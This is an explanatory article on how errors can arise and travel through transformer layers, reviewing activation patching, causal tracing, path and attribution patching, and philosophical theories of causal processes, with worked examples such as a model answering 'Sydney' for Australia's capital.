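# How Errors Move Through Transformer Layers: The Evidence from Activation Patching and Causal Tracing

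## What is there inside a transformer for an error to move through?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all such models are transformers: they pass the text through a stack of similarly built layers, usually several dozen, and produce a prediction at the top. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the layers compute, and part of that work concerns mistakes. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". The capital is Canberra, so something went wrong between the prompt and the answer. An early layer may have introduced the wrong city and later layers may have passed it on. A late layer may have written it just before the output. Or "Sydney" may have been a weak default that won because "Canberra" never turned up. (The example is an illustration,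 not a recorded failure of a particular model.)

Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what the layers hold and how one part of the computation can affect another.

### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. It then keeps one vector at each token's position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the small open Google model used in the *MicroLens* experiments (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), this vector has 2,560 numbers and there are 34 layers. One can picture the computation as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer.

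Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP. An attention head reads from the current position and earlier ones, and writes what it reads into the current one. If $x_j^{l-1}$ is the residual stream at position $j$ after layer $l-1$, then head $h$ of layer $l$ writes the following at position $n$:

$$a_n^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le n} \alpha_{n,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W^{l,h}$$

The weights $\alpha$ sum to one and determine which positions the head reads from. The matrix $W$ determines what information the head takes from those positions and in what form it writes the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that these are separate, so a head can read from the right position and still copy the wrong information.

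The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. A common interpretation is that the MLP acts as a kind of lookup table, in which each neuron responds to a pattern in the stream and adds a vector associated with that pattern.

Since every component only adds, the final state is a sum. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the state at the last position $n$ after all $L$ layers of $H$ heads each is

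$$x_n^{L} = x_n^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_n^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_n^{l}$$

where $x_n^0$ is the embedding and $m_n^l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$. The model multiplies this final state by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. A last step turns the logits into probabilities. (The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling that modern models apply before each component reads the stream and again before the unembedding.)

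Because each logit is a sum, the same error can arise in different ways. Suppose the logit is 14 for "Sydney" and 12 for "Canberra", so the model wrongly answers "Sydney". A component may have wrongly added 4 to "Sydney", or a component that normally adds 5 to "Canberra" may have added nothing. The output is the same in both cases, but only in the first did a component add false information.

### Up, across and back in through the text

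Information can move up the layers at a single position, because later layers can read what each layer adds to the stream. It can also move from one position to a later one, but only through attention. In the running example, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", whose embedding contains no information about Australia. To name an Australian city, the model needs at least one attention head to bring information over from the position of "Australia".

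An attention head can read earlier positions but not later ones, and a head in layer 20 reads what those positions held after layer 19. So within one run, a result that first appears in layer 30 cannot reach layer 5 at any position.

An error can get back to the bottom of the grid through the text. The model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again, and the token enters at the bottom as an embedding like any other. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a chat window hides this loop by showing the reply as one finished block. The loop also carries very little information. If "Sydney" was only slightly more probable than "Canberra", the word "Sydney" in the text does not record that, although later positions can still use attention to read the internal states that led up to it.

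Zahedi and colleagues observed the first two routes connecting. They gave Gemma the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes correctly with "Austin", and replaced single vectors in that run with the corresponding vectors from a run about Oakland, a procedure called activation patching. Replacing the vector at "Dallas" changed the answer only at layer 24 or below, while replacing the vector at the last token changed it only from layer 25 on. The information that decides the answer therefore stays at the city's position through most of the network, then moves to the last token's position and continues through the remaining layers there.

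### Staying in the stream and being read from it

Each layer can only add to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explain that information written there therefore stays until a later layer deletes it, which that layer can do by reading the information and writing its negative. They had seen hints of such deletion and guessed that it frees up room in a crowded vector.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that later attention heads in a four-layer model removed most of what one first-layer head had written to the residual stream. They measured how much of that head's output remained at each later point, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The figure stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads, then fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads were writing in the opposite direction, and together they cancelled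 about 90% of the original output. When the researchers stopped these six heads from reading the first-layer head's output, the figure stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were cancelling the output in response to reading it. This result covers one head in a very small model, and how common the behaviour is in large models remains open.

If information persists from layer to layer by default, finding an error in two layers is weak evidence that it was carried forward. Traces of "Sydney" in both layer 12 and layer 25 may only mean that nothing removed them in between. Before saying the error was carried forward, a researcher would want evidence that a later component used those traces.

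The Dallas experiment shows that information can be readable in the stream at a token without the model using it there to work out the answer. "Texas" is readable at the city token and, from layer 23, at the last token as well. Zahedi and colleagues edited the vector to replace "Texas" with "California" without changing the rest. At the city token, the edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of places. At the last token, it did so in at most 8%, and on the Dallas prompt it made the model output "California" instead of "Sacramento". They conclude that the model works out the capital from the copy of the state at the city token. This is plausible, but the edit moves the vector along only one direction, and the model could hold the state at the last token in another form that the edit misses.

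People often call the residual stream "linear", which can also be misleading. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt considers adding a vector $v$ to the stream halfway up. The final state does contain $v$ as one of its terms, but every later component now reads an altered stream. Because the MLPs and the normalisation are non-linear, all the later terms change as well, in ways that can't be predicted from the sum. The equation describes a finished run exactly, but researchers have to intervene to find out how the run would go with one term changed.

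### The instruments

The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer's vector, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It detects only content that is already in a form that favours an output token, but a layer may well hold something in a form that only other layers can use. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found the method unreliable on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposed training a small translator for each layer. Zahedi and colleagues used another refinement, the J-lens, which takes into account what later layers usually do with a vector. Across their prompts about American cities, the J-lens detected the U.S. state at the city token from about layer 7, while the logit lens detected it only from layer 22.

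*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that even a good lens reading is correlational, because it does not test what part the decoded word plays. This calls for particular care when looking for errors. At the last token of the Dallas prompt, the J-lens gives "Illinois" as its top word at several middle layers, "Washington" at layer 24 and "Dallas" from layer 26 to layer 30, yet the model correctly answers "Austin". If the model had answered wrongly, one of those words would have looked very much like the source of the error.

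Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the final state is a sum. It multiplies one component's output by the unembedding vector of a token, and so gives the amount that the component adds to that token's logit. Logits have no absolute scale, so a difference between two tokens is more informative:

$$c \cdot \left(W_U[\text{Sydney}] - W_U[\text{Canberra}]\right)$$

Here $c$ is the component's output at the last position, and a positive value means that it favours the wrong city. The measure leaves out the component's effects through later components, which may cancel its direct effect. Janiak and colleagues built prompts for which this omission makes the measure misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where attribution showed their early head favouring "bottom" over "top". When they fed the head 300 pieces of unrelated text in place of its normal input,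 the attribution hardly changed. The head was not responding to the cupboard, and its apparent contribution was half of a pair that mostly cancelled out.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal states, for instance whether a sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, the states differ in a way that tracks the property. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this shortfall the causal gap. A powerful enough probe may also learn the task itself from its training examples, and so detect a property that the model itself had not computed.

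Ablation intervenes by removing a component's contribution, setting it to zero or to an average over other inputs, and measuring how the output changes. If the answer changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the component mattered to the error, but the result doesn't show what the component was doing. It may have written "Sydney", suppressed "Canberra", or only helped to establish that the answer should be a city. If the answer doesn't change, the component may still have mattered, because later components sometimes make up for the missing one. Setting an output to zero can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

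Steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the residual stream. Using prompts that ask for a country's capital, Zahedi and colleagues pushed the last token's vector towards a different capital, and from layer 7 upwards that capital became the top prediction at least 90% of the time. Steering could presumably make Gemma answer "Sydney" in the same way. That would show that the direction can produce the error, but we would learn very little about how a model makes the same error without steering.

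### What makes content erroneous

None of these instruments detects falsehood as such. The residual stream has no "false" flag, and the model has no component dedicated to handling errors. Content is erroneous only in relation to a standard outside the model. For example, a vector that raises the logit of "Sydney" is helpful after "The Opera House is in the city of" and harmful after "The capital of Australia is". One has to state whether the standard is the facts, the context or the correct procedure, because these can conflict. If Sydney is the capital in a story, then "Sydney" fits the context but is factually wrong. The usual definition of hallucination, which van Duijn and colleagues give as plausible but factually incorrect content, covers only the facts.

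Gemma's failures show how hard it can be to identify the error. On the prompts about cities and capitals, most of its wrong answers stopped halfway. Asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa, it answered "Florida", which is the correct state but not the capital. In a successful run, the model seems to need that information to reach "Tallahassee", so the layers that supplied it probably did nothing wrong, and the fault lies in the later step from the state to its capital.

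Researchers have studied five kinds of error enough to compare them, and they differ in where the falsehood enters. The prompt may contain a false passage, such as an encyclopedia entry that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A user may suggest the wrong answer ("I think it's Sydney, but I'm not sure"), which puts the same word in the prompt but as the opinion of someone the model has been trained to please. The model may recall the fact incorrectly and produce "Sydney" although nothing in the prompt suggests it. It may make a mistake in a calculation, such as dropping the carry when adding 47 and 38 and getting 75, which is wrong by the rules of addition. Or it may already have written "Sydney" and have to continue from that answer, perhaps by saying that the national parliament is there too.

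The routes an error needs depend on where it starts. False text, a user's opinion and a mistake already on the page all start as tokens at the bottom of the grid, and attention has to carry their content to later positions before they can affect an answer. A misremembered capital or a lost carry starts without such a token, when some component writes the wrong content during the run or fails to write the right content.

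## How does activation patching trace an answer to a layer?

Activation patching, the procedure used in the Dallas experiment, compares two runs of a model that give different answers to find the internal states that account for the difference.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure with two prompts about landmarks.

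1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one chosen state with the one saved from the clean run. All later layers then compute from the altered state.

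If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied state contained something that separates the two runs. The researcher repeats the third run for every state of interest to map the effects across layers and positions. The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that positions in the two runs correspond. "Clean" and "corrupted" are only labels, since "Rome" is a correct answer to the Colosseum prompt.

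To measure the effect, one takes the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, and calls this difference $LD$. The normalised logit difference is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $LD$ is +3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run. The clean and corrupted runs differ by 5, and the patch raises $LD$ by 3 from its corrupted value, so the score is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means full recovery. Scores can fall outside this range. For example, a patch that lowered $LD$ to −3 would score −0.2.

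A patch can raise the score without changing the answer. With these numbers, the model switches to the clean answer once $LD$ rises above zero, which corresponds to a score of 0.4. A patch that scores 0.3 closes almost a third of the gap but leaves the answer unchanged.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this measure and its normalisation as standard. Logits are the natural unit because components add to them directly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Some studies use probabilities instead, and the choice can affect which components look important.

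### From gender bias to factual recall

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied to language models. In the paper's textbook example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The part of the drug's total effect that goes through the aspirin is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. To measure the indirect effect, a researcher would withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can run a model on the same text repeatedly.

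Vig and colleagues changed a word in the prompt instead of giving a drug. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To find how much of this change goes through a particular neuron, they patched that neuron's activation by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and giving the neuron the value it has for "man".

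They also studied attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 144 heads, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Intervening on 10 heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. They studied neurons on the shorter "said that" sentences and found the strongest effects in the embeddings and the first layer. So the layer they found depended on the component they patched and on the task.

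Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the method to factual recall and called their version causal tracing. They used 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") instead of writing a second prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings, and they repeated this ten times for each prompt.

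On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues report this gap, the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. They then put back one clean vector at a time. The most effective place before the end of the prompt was the last token of the subject, at layer 15, where a single vector raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 points on average. That is nearly half of the gap. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would be a rise of only about 6.5 points, so the exact height of the peak is unclear.)

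They call this region, in the middle layers at the last subject token, the early site. They also found a late site in the final layers at the last token of the prompt, which was expected because the model's prediction is computed from there. The early site was a new finding, and it suggested that a decisive step in processing the subject happens as soon as the model has processed the whole name.

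Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the early site, restoring MLP outputs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token. They also restored a clean vector at the subject while holding the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those from higher layers kept most of theirs. This fits the idea that middle-layer MLPs still have to process a low-layer vector, while a higher-layer vector already contains the result of that processing. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

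The same broad pattern appeared in smaller GPT-2 models and in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 and 20 billion parameters, although the peak was at different layers. Individual prompts could deviate from it, as when the decisive token for the maker of "Windows Media Player" was "Windows", the first word of the name. Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker early peak when they swapped in another subject instead of adding noise.

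These results concern the recovery of correct answers. GPT-2 XL completed all 1,000 facts correctly until the researchers scrambled the subject. The experiment therefore shows where the information behind "Seattle" sits when the model answers correctly, but not where a wrong city comes from when nothing has been scrambled. The early site may well be important there too, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

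In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) also applied causal tracing only to correctly answered examples. They used GPT-2 models that judged whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. Before further training, the models did poorly and the traces showed no causal pattern. A clear pattern appeared only after the researchers trained the models on the task. Gupta and colleagues had expected this, because a model that is guessing in the clean run will also be guessing in the corrupted run, which leaves hardly any difference for a patch to restore. Tracing an error likewise requires two runs that differ clearly in whether they produce it.

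### Restoring patches and damaging patches

Meng and colleagues copied clean states into a corrupted run. This restoring patch tests whether a state is sufficient to bring back the right answer. A damaging patch copies a corrupted state into the clean run, which tests whether the original state was necessary to keep the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising, and warn that their results can be very different.

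Suppose a model correctly completes "The capital of Australia is", and two attention heads each copy the word "Australia" to the last token. Either copy is enough to produce "Canberra". In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The capital of somewhere is", so there is no country for either head to copy.

- Damaging one head in the clean run does nothing, because the other head still supplies "Australia".
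- Restoring one head in the corrupted run does everything. The model now has the country and answers "Canberra".

Now suppose the model needs both heads, because one brings over "capital" and the other "Australia". The corrupted prompt is "The currency of Japan is".

- Damaging either head loses "Canberra". The model now has the capital of Japan or the currency of Australia to work with.
- Restoring either head in the corrupted run fails to bring "Canberra" back, for the same reason.

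Damaging one of the two heads and restoring one of them both leave the model with one clean head and one corrupted head. If one clean head is enough, the model gets the right answer both times, which counts as no effect for the damaging patch and full recovery for the restoring patch. If the model needs both clean heads, it gets the wrong answer both times.

Real models contain both arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda give examples of a later head that depends on an earlier one, so the model needs both, and of redundant backup heads, where one is enough. Some backup heads become active only when another head fails. This form of self-repair makes the effects of damaging patches look even weaker.

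If a prompt contains a false passage about Australia and two heads each copy "Sydney" from it, either copy is enough to produce the wrong answer. Restoring one head to its state from a truthful run leaves the error in place, because the other head still delivers "Sydney". Putting one misleading head into the truthful run makes the error appear. When an error has two redundant carriers, patching one head at a time therefore reveals them only if the patch is damaging. When a true answer has two redundant carriers, only restoring patches reveal them. A study that uses only restoring patches, like that of Meng and colleagues, could therefore overlook an error that reaches the output by several routes.

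### What to patch, and what a rising curve means

A patch can replace the whole residual stream at one position and layer, the output of one attention head or MLP, or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller parts once the relevant region is clear. But when Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP or attention layer, the effect was generally negligible, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. They took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers.

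Patching the residual stream at every position at once doesn't show which layer matters. As the equations in Meng and colleagues' paper show, each layer computes its output only from the states produced by the layer below. If all the states after layer 10 come from the clean run, layer 11 and every layer above it compute the same outputs as in the clean run. The patched run therefore ends in the clean output and scores 1, as it would if the patch were at layer 3 or layer 30.

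Patching one position at a time avoids this, but the ends of each curve are still the same for any model. Suppose the two prompts differ in a single token and end with the same token. Patching the differing token's position scores 1 before the first layer, because it turns one prompt into the other, and 0 after the final layer, because no component is left to read from that position. Patching the last token's position scores 0 before the first layer and 1 after the final layer. The informative result is where the scores change, such as between layers 24 and 25 in the Dallas experiment. If both curves are low at some layer in between, the information may be at a third position or divided among several.

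A rising curve is also easy to misread, because a whole-state patch replaces the sum of everything the layers have written at that position so far. Suppose patches at the last token score 0.1 after layer 19 and 0.8 after layer 20. The decisive information had arrived by layer 20, but the scores don't show which component brought it or where it came from. A head in layer 20 may have copied a result that MLPs at another position computed ten layers earlier, or layer 20 may have added the last of several necessary pieces, the earlier ones having no visible effect without it. In either case, it would be wrong to credit the whole increase of 0.7 to layer 20.

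Patching single components narrows this down, but the problem remains in a milder form. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", even though the head and both embeddings are still corrupted, because the neuron computed that output in the clean run from the head's clean output. A restoring patch in a late layer therefore includes the effects of the earlier computation that produced the patched value.

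Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, also argue that in large models, a component that looks important may only collect or amplify signals from other components. They propose swapping weights instead of activations. They take a base model and a copy further trained to follow instructions, give both the same input, and move one component's trained weights into the base model. If this recovers the internal state associated with following the instruction, the component's own weights probably contain part of the ability. In their analysis, the candidate sources were mostly in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signals, a distinction that activation patching alone could not have drawn.

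### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the altered state. Suppose patching an early head A and patching a later head B each change the answer. A may act only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these two arrangements.

Path patching measures how one attention head affects a later part of the model along chosen routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and "John gave a drink to" someone. The model prefers "Mary" to "John" on 99.3% of such sentences. The researchers made a second input by replacing the names with three unrelated ones. They then ran the original sentence, but replaced one head's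 output with its output from the second input. This change could reach a chosen receiver (the model's output or a later head) through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other attention heads. Everything after the receiver ran as usual.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Only a few heads had a strong direct effect on the logits. Three of them, in layers 9 and 10, favoured the correct name by reading from "Mary" and copying it to the output. They then made these three heads the receivers and looked for earlier heads that determine where the three read from. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the three away from "John" and, a step further back, heads that detect that "John" occurs twice. The full account links 26 heads in a definite order, which a map of separate patches would not have supplied.

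Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their explanation uses a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, the network computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In a normal run, $x_0$ to $x_3$ are copies of the same input, and each copy marks one path from the input to the output. Replacing only $x_3$ with the corrupted input tests whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ wrote. An ordinary patch of $f_0$ would also change $x_1$, mixing the direct effect of $f_0$ on the output with its effect through $f_1$.

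Researchers can also use this to test a complete explanation. They list the paths that are supposed to matter, give all the others a different input, and check whether the model still behaves the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction, the tendency to continue a repeated word as it continued before, so that after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" the model predicts "athan". An existing account described how two attention heads do this together. In a small two-layer model, the paths in that account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect by the study's measure. Adding further paths raised the figure to 48.6%, so even a well-understood behaviour in a small model can depend on many more paths than the obvious ones.

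### Estimating patches with gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for each component and pair of prompts. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each, or 1,200 heads. Patching each head once for 1,000 facts would take 1.2 million runs, and there are far more neurons and paths than heads.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that estimates all the effects together. Let $M$ be the score that one measures at the output, for instance the logit difference. Let $a$ be a component's state in the run that one wants to patch, and $\delta$ the difference between that state and its counterpart in the other run. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) sets out the exact effect and the estimate as follows:

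$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how steeply the score changes with a tiny change to each number in the state. Attribution patching treats this slope as constant over the whole distance $\delta$. For example, if the score initially rises at a rate of 2 per full distance $\delta$, the estimated effect of the full patch is 2, even if the curve flattens out and an exact patch would give only 1.

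The method is attractive because a single backward pass through the model, the same operation used in training, computes the gradients for all components at once. According to *AtP* (2024), each prompt pair requires two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. For GPT-2 XL, this would reduce the 1.2 million runs to about 3,000 passes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that the estimates can be far off, so it makes sense to use them to select the most promising components and then patch those exactly.

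### Building pairs of runs for errors

When researchers trace an error, they know the wrong answer in advance and can compare its logit with that of the right answer. If a model outputs "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, they measure the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney". They also need a run that ends in "Canberra", which serves as the clean run. A restoring patch copies a state from that run into the one that ends in "Sydney". It is hard to find two runs that give these different answers but are otherwise as similar as possible.

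When the error comes from the prompt, researchers can write a truthful and a misleading version of the prompt that end with the same question. One version might include the passage "The encyclopedia gives the capital of Australia as Canberra", and the other might replace "Canberra" with "Sydney". If the error comes from a user's opinion, the pair could be "I think it's Canberra" and "I think it's Sydney". Patching activations from one version into the other would then show where the model stores the name from the prompt and at which layer the name reaches the last token.

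Patching between such a pair cannot find components that respond only to what the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that process the person, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country. Similarly, both versions of the encyclopedia prompt may lead the model to copy the city it has just read. The components that make it rely on the passage would then be in the same state in both runs, so patching them would change nothing. Replacing the truthful passage with one on an unrelated subject could reveal these components, because the model would have to answer from memory, but the two runs would also differ in many irrelevant ways. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow differences to explore and a wide range of prompts to confirm the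 result, which seems sensible here too.

Wang and colleagues came close to creating a pair of this kind. They knew that GPT-2 small relies on spotting the repeated name, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces the two people and the part in which John gives something away. With both names repeated, the model preferred the wrong name, "John", in 23.4% of cases. Changing one word, so that the inserted sentence was about John, reduced this to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues did not fully explain the failures and left further study to later work, but a researcher could choose the sentences on which the model fails and patch between the two versions.

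Errors that the model makes by itself are harder to trace, because the prompt contains no false word to distinguish one run from another. One option is to sample several answers to the same prompt. Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question may get a right answer in one sample and a wrong answer in another. For example, a model asked to add 47 and 38 and then double the result might write 85 and then 170 in one sample, but 75 and then 150 in another.

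Until the two samples in this pair diverge, the model has processed the same text, so its internal states are the same in both runs, apart from tiny rounding differences. Copying those states from one run to the other has no effect, so the pair cannot explain why the model gave 75 enough probability to be sampled. The states differ from the first different token onwards, and patching them there can show how the written 75 leads to 150.

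To study how the mistake arose, the researcher needs a difference that exists before the model writes its answer. One option is to reword the question so that the model gets it right. The new tokens may not line up with the original ones, though, which restricts patching to positions that correspond, such as the last token. Another option is to keep the prompt fixed and compare two models. Alongside their weight experiments, Sun and colleagues gave the base model and its further-trained copy the same input and moved activations from the copy into the base model. The same design could compare a model that says "Sydney" with a version that has learned to say "Canberra". However, the two would probably differ in more than this one fact, so the patch could also bring over other effects of the training.

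## What would show that a falsehood is carried from layer to layer?

A patch that changes a model's answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra" shows that the replaced state affected the answer. It doesn't show that the state contained "Sydney", or that later layers got "Sydney" from it. To say that a model carries a falsehood from layer to layer is to make three claims, any of which could be false: the falsehood is in the internal states at an early layer, it is in later states because it was in the earlier ones, and the model answers wrongly because of it.

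Philosophers of science have worked on the similar problem of distinguishing physical processes that carry an influence along from those that only look as if they do.

### A mark on a beam of light

Wesley Salmon proposed in his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* that a causal process is one that can transmit a mark. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* words it, a single local interaction makes the mark, which must then appear at every later stage "without additional interactions". Salmon's standard example is a rotating spotlight in the middle of a round building. If someone puts a red filter in the beam, the light stays red from the filter to the wall. A filter held against the wall also turns the spot of light red, but the spot is white again as soon as it moves on, because the spot at one place does not produce the spot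 at the next. Salmon called the moving spot a pseudo process.

A patch is much like a mark, since it is a local change whose effect researchers look for in later layers. But a transformer always has additional interactions, because every layer adds to the residual stream. Sound waves raise the same difficulty. They exist only through constant interactions in a medium, so Salmon's wording seems to exclude them. For a transformer, a workable substitute is to require only that no later component writes the same content again, which researchers have to check.

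The philosopher Nancy Cartwright found a more serious problem. Suppose that just before someone holds the red filter against the wall, someone else fits a red lens to the spotlight. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red afterwards, so it appears to transmit the mark. To exclude this case, Salmon had to add a requirement that the spot would have stayed white without the filter. His theory now depended on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. Philip Kitcher objected that the theory relied on the counterfactuals and could do without the processes. Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, also concludes that the mark theory reduces to a counterfactual one.

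In *Causality without Counterfactuals* (1994), Salmon stopped using the mark to define causal processes but kept it as an experimental method for tracing them, as scientists do with radioactive tracers. He based his new definition on Phil Dowe's proposal in *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* (1992). On Dowe's account, a causal process is the history of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge, and processes interact causally when they exchange such a quantity. Salmon added that the process must transmit the quantity, which means having it at every point between two places without exchanging any along the way. He needed this requirement because the part of the wall under the moving spot always has energy from the light, but each part gets that energy from the spotlight, not from the part lit before it.

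*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) asks what the conserved quantity in a transformer could be and leaves the question open. It is hard to think of a good candidate. When an attention head copies "Sydney" to the last token, "Sydney" also stays where it was, so there are now two copies and the positions have exchanged nothing. One could invent a quantity that stays constant along a chosen route, but John Norton warns, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that such artificial quantities can make any process count as causal.

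Counterfactuals are also much less of a problem here than they were for Salmon because, as Mueller points out, researchers can run the alternative case. In Cartwright's example, they would repeat the same evening without the filter and find that the spot turns red anyway.

### Four tests

The tests below combine the methods described so far, but the field has not agreed on them as a standard. They compare a wrong run, in which the model answers "Sydney", with a truthful run, in which it answers "Canberra".

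1. **Reading:** a lens or probe finds "Sydney" in successive states on the way to the output, starting well before the last layers.
2. **Removal:** replacing those states makes "Sydney" disappear from later states and from the answer.
3. **Transplant:** copying those states into the truthful run makes the model answer "Sydney", and not just any wrong city.
4. **Content:** the copied states contain "Sydney" itself, not a cue from which later layers work out "Sydney".

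The distance matters because the last token's state after the final layer would pass the removal and transplant tests for any error at all.

The reading test is the weakest, because "Sydney" may be readable without contributing to the error. For example, a passage saying that the capital is Canberra and not Sydney would put both names into the stream. In a billiards example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a player chalks the white ball, which then hits the black ball and sinks it. The white ball carries the chalk mark across the table, but the mark does not help sink the black ball.

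The result of the removal test depends on which state replaces the old one. A state from the truthful run removes "Sydney" but may also supply "Canberra". In the earlier example, the logits were 14 for "Sydney" and 12 for "Canberra". "Canberra" would lead by 2 if the patch only lowered "Sydney" to 10, or if it only raised "Canberra" to 16. The normalised logit difference is the same in both cases, but the patch removes something false only in the first. Researchers should therefore report the two logits separately and repeat the test with a neutral state, taken from a run in which neither city comes up.

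Researchers should also measure the effect of the earlier layer on the answer itself. Mueller shows that even if layer 25 depends on layer 12, and the answer depends on layer 25, the answer may not depend on layer 12. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks unless everything passes through one bottleneck.

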